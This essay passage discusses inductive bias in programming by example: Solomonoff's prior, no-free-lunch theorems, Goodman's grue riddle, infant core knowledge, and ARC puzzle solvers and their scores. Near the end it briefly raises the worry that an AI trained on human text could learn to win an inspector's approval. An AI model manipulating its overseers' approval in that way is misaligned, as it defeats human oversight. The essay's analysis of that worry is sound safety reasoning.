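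The best-known candidate for a prior that owes nothing to people comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Take a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of bits. Give each program p a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length, so that every extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one. The prior weight of an output x is the total for all the programs that produce it:

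m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every p with U(p) = x.

The shortest programs dominate this sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) to within a constant factor. It also states that programs at least k bits longer than the shortest together contribute at most a fraction C·2^(−k) of the weight, for some constant C.

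A synthesizer could weight consistent programs in the same way. The zebra program would then get very little weight, because it has to spell out "Grace Hopper" and "zebra". At eight bits a character, that adds 136 bits, which divides its weight by 2¹³⁶. Solomonoff's prior uses no information about people, and no computer can calculate it exactly, since that would require knowing which programs halt. But a search that tries short programs first applies a similar preference.

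But the formula refers to U, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Solomonoff's defenders reply with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the values of K measured on U and V differ by at most c. The proof is that either machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter, which adds at most the interpreter's length. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) illustrates this with a constant equal to the length of an interpreter written in LISP.

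This is more reassuring when there is more data. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that the constant between LISP and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. The outputs people type into spreadsheets are short. "Rashid, R" is nine characters, or 72 bits, while even a tiny interpreter of 125 characters would be 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore allows two machines to differ on which program is simpler by more bits than the whole example contains. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem does not show how quickly the machine's influence fades as strings get longer.

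When a sequence is short, the choice of universal machine can completely determine what Solomonoff's method predicts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a run of zeros. On a "natural" machine, a string of only zeros is simpler than one that switches to ones partway through, but on a "gruesome" machine (an allusion to Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue"), the string that switches is simpler. Without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's method gives no reason to expect another zero.

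*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine used to define that complexity adds at most a constant number of errors. This is a strong guarantee for an endless sequence, but in a spreadsheet, a constant of 1,000 errors could cover every row in the column. The paper also considers requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some reference machine, and finds that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

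*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests a more practical remedy: putting background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The combined string is then so long that the choice of machine hardly matters. This would probably work for columns of names, but it requires giving the synthesizer a library that people wrote, which the second premise is meant to avoid.

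Solomonoff's prior isn't neutral, because choosing the machine means choosing a preference. That preference needn't reflect how people write names, since an engineer could use the smallest known universal machine. But nothing guarantees that such a machine would rank A above D, or above something much stranger, after a single row.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, are often taken to show that no preference is better than any other. A small case shows how they work. Suppose a function assigns yes or no to each of three inputs, and a learner has seen two of the answers. Two functions fit, one with yes for the third input and one with no. Any method of guessing the third answer is right half the time, averaged over all possible functions.

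Experience alone doesn't get around this. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems? (2020)* describes a hypothetical scientist who tests several learning algorithms on held-out data and uses the one that does best. This procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so under the same averaging it does no better than a rival's procedure, even if the rival always chooses the algorithm with the worst score.

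The result depends on giving every function equal weight, and almost all functions are patternless. With a thousand possible inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no functions, and programs shorter than 100 bits can compute fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The functions people want to specify by example are among those few. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning when the data have low complexity.

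Some versions of the theorem don't rely on an average. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and counts a learner as successful if it makes no errors from some point on. From that point, the learner's own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it can master is therefore fixed by a finite opening, so there are only countably many of them, while it fails on uncountably many. Belot also quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that there can be no "cleverest learning machine". For any computable learner, Putnam constructs a regularity it can't extrapolate, and then a second learner that can extrapolate this regularity and everything the first could.

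*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning (2022)* draws a more limited lesson that applies well to synthesizers. A learner that works from data alone must have some built-in bias, and no such learner is universal. But many standard algorithms also take a model as an input and can be justified relative to that model. PROSE works this way, with an engineer supplying the language. If the target program is in that language, a search that finds every program consistent with the examples will find it. The search can't determine whether the engineer chose a good language.

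A synthesizer therefore needs a bias, but none of these theorems requires the bias to come from people. Gold's learner succeeds with a list in any order, and the sample-size formula depends on the target's weight, regardless of how that weight was assigned. But the theorems give no reason to expect that a bias from another source will rank the programs people want near the top after one or two rows. "Last word, comma, first letter of the first word" is a very short program in a language that already has words and letters. On a machine whose only built-in concept is the bit, the program also has to define what a word is, and a rule that makes no sense to anybody might well be shorter.

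## Goodman's grue problem and the search for a neutral vocabulary

Which program is shortest depends on the words the programming language already has. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary language and called it the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. David Hume's old riddle was whether anything justifies such reasoning. Goodman asked instead why some rules gain support from the cases that fit them while others do not.

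If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that every man there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the form of the sentences can't account for this difference, because both inferences go from one case to all cases in the same way.

### Grue and bleen

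Goodman's best-known example is the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. An emerald can be grue without ever changing colour.

Suppose every emerald that gemmologists have examined so far is green. Then every one of them is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

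An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" includes a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule along these lines, limiting induction to predicates whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman's answer uses a companion word, "bleen", for things that are examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green.

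| | Examined before 2030 | Not examined before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a definition of "green": a thing is green if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. This definition mentions a date, just as the English definitions of "grue" and "bleen" do, so Carnap's rule allows "green" in English and forbids it in their language.

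### Two rules for a column of dates

Goodman's problem can also arise in a spreadsheet. Suppose a column holds due dates and the user wants the day of the month from each. Most spreadsheet languages have the functions DAY and MONTH. Another language might have DONTH, which gives the day for dates before 2030 and the month from then on, and MODAY, which does the reverse.

| Due date | DAY | DONTH |
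|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 November 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 July 2029 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 June 2030 | 9 | 6 |

If the user fills in only the first three rows, DAY and DONTH both fit the examples. In the usual language, DAY is one word, while DONTH takes a conditional: "if the date is before 2030, DAY; otherwise MONTH." In the other language, DONTH is one word and DAY takes the conditional: "if the date is before 2030, DONTH; otherwise MODAY." A synthesizer that prefers short programs will return DAY in the usual language and DONTH in the other. Length counted heavily against the zebra program, but it counts against DONTH only if we have already chosen the usual language.

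Unlike the gemmologist, who can't examine an emerald from 2031 today, the spreadsheet user can type the 2030 row now and rule out DONTH. But a function that switches in 2040 would still fit the examples.

Applied to programming by example, the riddle becomes an argument against specifying tasks without language:

1. To generalise from examples, a machine has to treat some new cases as like the old ones.
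2. Which cases count as alike depends on which predicates are basic.
3. The examples do not determine which predicates are basic.
4. So the machine must get its vocabulary from somewhere other than the examples.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a machine that treated no new case like an old one could only repeat what it had seen. The symmetry between the two languages supports the third premise. Past successes don't help, because DONTH would also have succeeded on every earlier task, as long as the dates fell before 2030. In Zorn's spreadsheet, where the synthesizer counted six slashes, no number of rows could have given it a word for the pictures folder.

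The four-line argument above supports only the conclusion that a machine needs some vocabulary, if "vocabulary" includes any built-in standard of likeness. It does not establish that the vocabulary must be a language or that it must come from people. The replies to Goodman bear on both of these further claims, because most of the replies are proposals about where the vocabulary comes from.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

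In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses programmers' familiarity with translating between languages to explain the riddle. He imagines a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. If the language can also add, subtract and halve, a programmer can compute xy as (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) − F(0, y))/2. For 3 × 4, this is (62 − 42 + 4)/2 = 12. The programmer can write everything that other programmers write, but different programs will be "simple" in this language.

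Aaronson doesn't claim that this solves the riddle. He suggests looking separately at how fast hypotheses grow in length as the learning problem gets larger. Replacing multiplication with F adds one definition to a program, which matters little if the program is long. But as with the invariance theorem, this helps little when the user has typed only three rows.

A theorem in *Law without law* (2017) has the same limit. The theorem is roughly that a computable yes-or-no test that has given "yes" for long enough will very probably keep doing so. It applies both to an ordinary test and to a grue-like version that reverses its answer after some enormous number of observations, N, but the two can't both keep giving "yes" past N. *Law without law* responds that the theorem holds only in the long run, so it offers no guidance to an observer who hasn't reached N.

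In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis showed that any theory, however complicated, can be made as simple as a theory can be by introducing a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The whole theory then becomes "everything is F". A synthesizer's designer could do the same for the zebra program by giving it a one-letter name. So simplicity can guide a choice only after something has limited the basic vocabulary.

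### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have made far more predictions with it, or with other words for the same things. He called a hypothesis projectible if some cases support it, none contradict it, some remain unexamined, and every conflicting hypothesis is ruled out by one with better-entrenched predicates. If two conflicting hypotheses fit the cases equally well and neither has better-entrenched predicates, he counted neither as projectible. A synthesizer that followed this rule would ask the user in such a case, which is more careful than returning the first program it finds.

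Entrenchment favors DAY over DONTH because people have often wanted the day of the month and never DONTH. Flash Fill's learned ranking works similarly. But entrenchment doesn't help someone trying to keep human information out, because it consists of a community's habits with words.

A machine could instead build up its own history. But if its language started with DONTH, by the end of 2029 it would have a long record of successful predictions with DONTH. Entrenchment preserves whatever vocabulary the machine began with until a case contradicts it.

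This wouldn't have troubled Goodman. He thought we justify rules of inference by adjusting them until they agree with the particular inferences we accept, and he didn't think anyone could ask for more justification than that. Entrenchment was his account of how people choose predicates, and he wasn't looking for a choice that would be right for any possible reasoner.

### Similarity without words

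Animals generalise without words, as the American philosopher W. V. Quine emphasised in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some "prior spacing of qualities" an animal could never form a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike.

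He thought that natural selection had shaped this sense of similarity to fit the regularities of nature. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that this sense changes as a person grows up and that science eventually replaces it with standards further removed from the senses. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a similar explanation for colour, which is that it was useful for our ancestors to recognise green things but not grue things.

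Quine's animals show that a vocabulary needn't be a language, but they help less with Goodman's riddle. An ancestor that sorted things into grue and bleen would have behaved exactly like one that sorted them into green and blue before 2030, so natural selection can't yet have favoured either. Evolution explains why people group emeralds as they do, but it gives no independent reason to expect that grouping to keep working.

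Goodman had shown, in his criticism of Carnap, that knowing which pairs of things are alike isn't enough to recover the properties they share. Suppose there are three striped patches, one green and black, one black and red, and one red and green. Any two of them share a colour, so any two are alike. Carnap's method groups things when every pair among them is alike, and treats each group as sharing a property. It would group the three patches together, though no colour appears on all of them. To recover the colours correctly, one has to know in what respect two patches are alike.

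Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, treats the respects in which things are similar as dimensions. In his conceptual spaces, each thing is a point, and colour has three dimensions: hue (which runs in a circle), saturation and brightness. He counts a property as natural only if its region is convex, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in the region. Green's region is convex because any shade between two greens is also green. Grue also needs a time dimension, and its region is not convex. Halfway between a green emerald examined in 2020 and a blue one first examined in 2032 is a turquoise one examined in 2026, which isn't grue.

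The convexity test favours green over grue only with the right dimensions. If a scale that swaps green and blue in 2030 replaces hue, grue becomes convex and green does not. Gärdenfors can reply that psychologists have worked out the dimensions of colour from people's judgements of similarity, and that the swapped scale doesn't match those judgements. That is a good reply if the aim is to describe human concepts, but it also means that the dimensions contain information from people, even though they aren't words.

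Experiments can partly answer whether a machine could manage with a non-human standard of likeness. Image classifiers built from deep neural networks rely in part on pixel patterns that people can't interpret. These patterns leave the classifiers open to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. Buckner connects adversarial examples with Goodman's riddle because the same patterns can also help a classifier label new photographs correctly. A feature can therefore be useful for generalising even if it means nothing to people. The classifiers still depend on human information, since people chose the photographs and the labels, but their features didn't have to match human ones.

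### Natural properties

Lewis looked for a standard that didn't depend on any creature's sense of similarity. In the broadest sense of "property", the members of any collection share at least one, which is belonging to that collection. Lewis wrote that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He held that some properties mark real divisions in the world, and called the most fundamental of these perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. To prevent the trick with F, he proposed comparing theories only in a vocabulary of perfectly natural properties.

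The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that philosophers who accept this idea take naturalness to be objective. On their view, having an electric charge would be more natural than having an electric charge and not being part of a fish, even if there had never been any intelligent life. A vocabulary of natural properties would therefore not depend on people, which is what the argument for examples needs.

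Nobody has a list of the perfectly natural properties, though Lewis expected physics to supply one eventually. Until it does, Pruss (2021) suggests measuring complexity against the properties that are natural "for us", meaning those we can observe directly. That makes green simple and grue complex, but it also makes the measure depend on human senses again. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) identifies the projectible statements with state-of-the-art scientific models. This is more promising for emeralds than for spreadsheets, because scientific models don't cover what a user wants from a column of due dates.

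Even a complete list might not separate green from grue. The philosopher Ted Sider raised the worry that both may need infinitely long definitions in the terms of physics, in which case neither definition would be shorter. Naturalness also fits poorly with how people learn from examples. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson points out that colours are easy to generalise about even though they are not especially natural.

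Jade presents another difficulty for the view that naturalness determines how far people should generalise. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, which suggests that being jade is less natural than being turquoise. The view therefore implies that people should have been more cautious in generalising about jade even before Damour's discovery, when they had no way of knowing that it was two minerals.

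Lewis also used naturalness to explain what people mean, which is closer to a synthesizer's problem than predicting the colour of emeralds. He took up Saul Kripke's puzzle about an operation called quaddition, which in one version gives the same answer as addition when the sum is below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The answers of someone who has only done small sums fit both operations, so the puzzle is what makes it true that this person was adding.

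Lewis answers that "addition can win by default". Quaddition is less natural, so a person has to do something unusual to count as intending it, such as deciding to tease philosophers. He thinks a preference for natural properties is part of interpretation itself, not a discovery about human psychology, because we could not work out what anyone means if we treated all properties as equally good candidates. If Lewis is right, a synthesizer could rank DAY above DONTH without any information about people.

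### When the target is a human convention

DAY has competitors besides DONTH, and it isn't a very natural function itself. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so 14 March 2026 is 46,095. Suppose a synthesizer whose language has only arithmetic is given that number as the input and 14 as the desired output. It could subtract 46,081, which gives the right day for every date in March 2026, so more examples from that month wouldn't rule it out. For 1 April, the same program gives 32. A program that works all year needs the lengths of the months and the rule for leap years, which makes it much longer.

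This mistake arose without anyone inventing a strange predicate. Subtraction is about as neutral as an operation can be. DAY is the odd one, since it counts up to 28, 29, 30 or 31, depending on the month and year, and then starts again at 1. It fails Gärdenfors's test on a plain timeline, because 20 March lies between 14 March and 14 April but has a different DAY value. A reasoner unfamiliar with calendars would have as much reason to distrust DAY as we have to distrust grue.

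If the cell contained the text "2026-03-14" instead, copying the last two characters would be enough. A synthesizer could find that rule without a calendar because whoever wrote the date in that form had already used one. The human information would then be in the input rather than in the program language.

Goodman's argument doesn't show that every vocabulary must come from people, since a machine could get part of its vocabulary from its sensors. A light sensor can detect green by itself, but detecting grue also requires a clock, so a machine with only the light sensor would generalise about emeralds much as people do. Lacking a clock doesn't help with a column of dates, because the machine is given the dates. And when the target is a human convention, as it is for most spreadsheet work, a vocabulary that doesn't come from people will usually make the target look complicated and some other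 rule look simple.

Lewis's full theory allows for this. Besides preferring natural properties, an interpreter should credit people with attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Someone who has used calendars and types 14 next to 14 March probably wants the day of the month. A machine that reasoned this way would be using a human model.

Engineers have the easier option of evading the problem. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), John McCarthy wrote that some philosophical problems "must be solved for successful AI" and that others "must be evaded". He put natural kinds in the second group. For a column of dates, an engineer can add DAY to the synthesizer's language. The synthesizer will then find the right program from one or two examples, without any representation of the user.

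## Whether puzzles like ARC need human core knowledge

The day of the month is a human convention, so it's not surprising that a synthesizer needs human help to find it. Puzzles made of coloured squares seem to depend less on such conventions. The best-known set is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which each puzzle consists of a few input-output pairs and no words. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created it, wanted puzzles that require no language or schooling. But he thought every test requires some prior knowledge, and he took his list of permitted knowledge from research on babies.

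### What babies start with

Quine could only speculate about what an innate sense of similarity contains, but developmental psychologists have since studied it in experiments. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people begin life with four systems of knowledge (about objects, agents, number and geometry) and build later skills and beliefs on them.

Infants expect objects to hold together as they move, to travel along connected paths and to affect one another only by touching. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks show some of these abilities before they have seen anything. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at once. Adults can track three or four, and they lose track of things that violate these expectations. Spelke and Kinzler treat such limits as signatures that identify the same system in people of different ages and in other species.

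Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently and to respond to one another, but not necessarily to follow the rules for objects. The number system is approximate. Six-month-olds can tell two quantities apart when one is twice the other, and adults can when one is 15 to 30 percent larger. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers above three, compare large numbers as accurately as educated French adults. The geometry system covers the distances, angles and directions of surrounding surfaces. Disoriented children use a room's shape to regain their bearings, and under some conditions they ignore a coloured wall that would help.

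The list isn't final. Spelke and Kinzler suggested a fifth system, for telling members of one's own group from outsiders, and Spelke counts at least six in *Precis of What Babies Know*.

Chicks and monkeys also have parts of this core knowledge, so it isn't specifically human. Spelke and Kinzler add that its principles are accurate at the scale at which animals perceive and act, but fail for very small and very large things. A machine might therefore learn from watching the world, without any information about people, that objects hold together. The agent system is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid, because it is a simple model of minds, though not only human ones.

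### A puzzle worked through

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A fair comparison of two systems then depends on what each started with. Chollet therefore limited ARC to core knowledge, which people share, and ruled out words, learned symbols such as arrows, and concepts such as "cat" or "dog".

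An ARC puzzle has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average. Each input and output is a grid of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The solver then receives a new input and must produce the output grid, with the correct size and every square right. Chollet allowed three attempts, but random guessing is very unlikely to succeed because a 9-by-10 grid, which is about the median size, can be filled in 10⁹⁰ ways.

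In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. Here is a smaller puzzle based on the same idea, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square.

```
            Input              Output

Example 1   R . . . . B . .    . . . R . B . .
            R R . . . B . .    . . . R R B . .

Example 2   . R . . . B . .    . . . . R B . .
            . R . . . B . .    . . . . R B . .

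Test        R R R . . . . B    ?
            . . . . . . . B
```

A person might solve it in these steps.

| Step | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|
| Treat the three touching red squares in Example 1 as one thing | Objects hold together |
| Recognise the same red thing in the output, in a new place | Objects persist |
| Notice that it has moved in a straight line towards the blue thing | Geometry, and perhaps goals |
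| Notice that it stopped where the two touch | Objects affect each other by contact |

On the test, the red bar moves four squares, so the top row becomes ". . . . R R R B". Solvers don't need to think about goals to work this out. ARC grids do not represent time, but Chollet notes that people can often read a pair of grids as the start and end of an intentional process.

The rule "move every red square three columns to the right" also fits both examples. On the test it gives ". . . R R R . B", which leaves a gap between the red squares and the blue one. The rule is short and doesn't require the solver to group squares into objects.

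Core knowledge doesn't exclude the unintended rule, since it includes both directions and small numbers. Most people would presumably prefer the first rule because it explains why the red shape stops where it does, while nothing in the grid accounts for the number three. So core knowledge can supply the vocabulary of a program language, as DAY does for dates, but the solver still needs a way to rank the programs that fit. Chollet suggested building core knowledge into a domain-specific language, searching for programs that fit the pairs, and choosing among them with a criterion that engineers might train on solutions to earlier puzzles. He did not expect the simplest consistent program to generalise well.

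### Two versions of the claim

The claim that learning an abstract rule from a few examples takes core knowledge could mean that any solver needs it, whatever the puzzles are about, or that ARC puzzles need it because people wrote them for other people to solve. If only the second is true, a machine without core knowledge might do well on other puzzles, including some that baffle people.

Chollet's arguments mostly support the second version. He appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner must make some assumptions, but not which ones. He also argues that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. They can navigate in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Chollet concludes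 that a test of general intelligence should openly use human intelligence as its yardstick. He defines the space of ARC tasks as anything that pairs of grids can express using only core knowledge, so it is almost true by definition that core knowledge helps.

The actual puzzles may not stay within that limit. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduces a related set of puzzles organised by concept, describes the knowledge ARC requires as "enormously open-ended", since even recognising an object can depend on context. Chollet also considers it unclear whether ARC correctly captures the priors that people are born with.

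### Explaining the puzzles in words

If ARC puzzles rely on concepts that people share, people should be able to explain the rules to one another without showing the examples. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), using 400 ARC puzzles and 323 paid participants. One participant, the describer, studied the examples, wrote instructions and then had to solve the puzzle. If the describer failed, the researchers discarded the instructions. Another participant, the builder, received only the instructions and a new input grid.

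At least one builder produced the right output for 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%). But builders succeeded in only about half of their attempts, even though describers could read all the earlier descriptions of the same puzzle that had passed the check.

The researchers called the collection LARC and labelled 532 phrases from its successful instructions. About half mentioned objects, and three-quarters of those described spatial relations, which fits the idea that people use the core knowledge systems for objects and geometry. But only 5% of the operations on objects were physical interactions, and most were graphical transformations, so ARC is more like a drawing program than the world of solid objects that infants learn about.

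Describers also told the builder which ideas were relevant and how to check the result, each about as often as they said what to do. The successful descriptions used 642 different words. Acquaviva and colleagues contrast this with the few commands in a typical domain-specific language, which they call a "single point of failure" because every solution must fit within it.

LARC is good evidence that the rules of most ARC puzzles are easy to express in human concepts, but it doesn't establish that a solver must have those concepts. A machine could find a different rule that produces the same grids, and LARC would not have revealed it because every describer and builder was human.

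### Patterns that people didn't make

Comparing the two versions of the claim requires puzzles that people didn't make. Sreejan Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) produced some in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*. They used 4-by-4 boards of red and white tiles, of which there are 65,536. To learn which boards people expect, they covered one tile and asked a participant what colour it should be if "a very simple rule" had generated the board. They then passed the result to another participant with a different tile covered, and so on. The more often a board came up, the more strongly people expected it.

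For comparison, they trained a small neural network to predict a covered tile on these boards, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. Starting from random boards, the network then did what the participants had done. The boards it produced had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but no person had chosen them.

Both sets of boards then served as levels in a game. The player starts with one red tile showing and tries to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few white tiles as possible. People did better on the boards that came from people. Kumar and colleagues also trained an AI agent for a million games on boards from people, then tested it on new boards of both kinds. The agent did better on the network's boards, although it had never trained on them.

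This result counts against the first version of the claim, because the agent learned to exploit regularities without sharing people's preferences. The evidence is limited, since a neural network generated the control boards, and they may have particularly suited another neural network. The experiment also shows that training a machine on patterns from people doesn't automatically give it human preferences.

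Kumar and colleagues found two ways to make the agent more human-like. The first was to also train it to predict a numerical representation of a written description of each board. When people had written the descriptions, the agent got better at the boards from people and worse at the others. The effect was weaker when the descriptions only listed the row and column of each red tile.

The second way used programs instead of words. DreamCoder, a program synthesizer, wrote programs that drew each board with a movable pen. It could add code that it reused to its language as a new command. Predicting a representation of these programs also made the agent more human-like, and again the effect was weaker without the new commands. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but the correlation was significant only when DreamCoder could add commands.

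DreamCoder therefore arrived at some of the same abstractions as people by making its programs shorter. It did this without language, but it needed the boards, which came from people's judgements about what a simple rule would produce.

### The scores in late 2026

ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original set, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The player chooses what to try, so this version isn't strictly programming by example.

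The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published its latest competition results on 4 December. The machine scores for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in this table are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Version | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Most people easily solve over 80% of a sample | 90.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | People with no training can solve every puzzle | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry) |
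| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 81.2% in the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Progress was slow at first. As of 2021, the best systems had solved at most 20% of the puzzles in an ARC competition (Acquaviva et al., 2021). The best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025.

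ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a player needs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a baseline from first-time human players. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

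*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading competition entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. For ARC-AGI-2, independent agents running on the model write programs and test them on the examples, then another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Language models can act as general synthesizers because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code. Most of this system's priors come from that training, and it doesn't depend on a hand-written list of core knowledge.

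Chollet's original suggestion has worked less well so far. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a solver with no neural network. It searches for programs that compress the examples, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 and costs far less than a cent per puzzle.

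Part of the difficulty may be that some of what people know about shapes is hard to write as a program. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained one neural network to write a program for each puzzle and another to predict the output grid directly. The networks had the same architecture and training problems but solved quite different puzzles. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer perceptual concepts. The training problems came from variations on programs that solve ARC's own training puzzles, so this system also drew on puzzles that people had made.

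### Solvers that have never read anything

Some researchers have trained solvers without any human text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, has about seven million parameters and starts with random weights. It repeatedly passes a draft answer through the same network, improving it each time. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for a simplified version. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got similar results from a small network after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card.

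These scores are no longer the highest for models of this kind. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

A solver can therefore do well on ARC without language and without an engineer writing core knowledge into it. But TRM and Vakde's network learned from ARC's own puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that the public training puzzles are meant to expose solvers to all the core knowledge that the other puzzles require. Vakde also observes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles.

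*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) examines how much solvers depend on pretraining on a large set of puzzles. It compares TRM with VARC, a model that treats the grids as images. After pretraining, both can train further on the examples of the puzzle they are about to solve. Without pretraining, TRM performed much worse, but VARC remained competitive.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released in 2025, uses no training set. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone, to encode the grids compactly. It solved about 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike unless the examples distinguish between them. They also gave it operations that work along rows, columns and diagonals. These choices make sense to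 someone who knows what ARC puzzles look like, so the design contains human knowledge even though the network doesn't train on other puzzles.

Results from these solvers can't establish whether learning abstract rules requires core knowledge in general, because researchers tested them all on puzzles that people had designed around it. The agent that Kumar and colleagues trained is better evidence, though only for boards of sixteen tiles. The scores also don't measure how much human text helps. On the same ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, Frieder's entry scored 87.22 and the best-documented score for a solver trained from scratch was 35.69, but Frieder's language model began with about 2,300 times as many parameters.

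The difference matters more for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about human models. A language model's training text describes what people want, approve of and tend to overlook. A network that has only processed coloured grids has much narrower information about people, limited to which patterns they find natural and which puzzles they consider fair. It would have difficulty learning from the grids how to win an inspector's approval.

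Without that knowledge, the network also can't do tasks such as abbreviating a name or reading a date. To prepare it for a new kind of task, someone would have to make another training set like the 400 puzzles that came with ARC, and each new puzzle would add that person's idea of the obvious way to continue.

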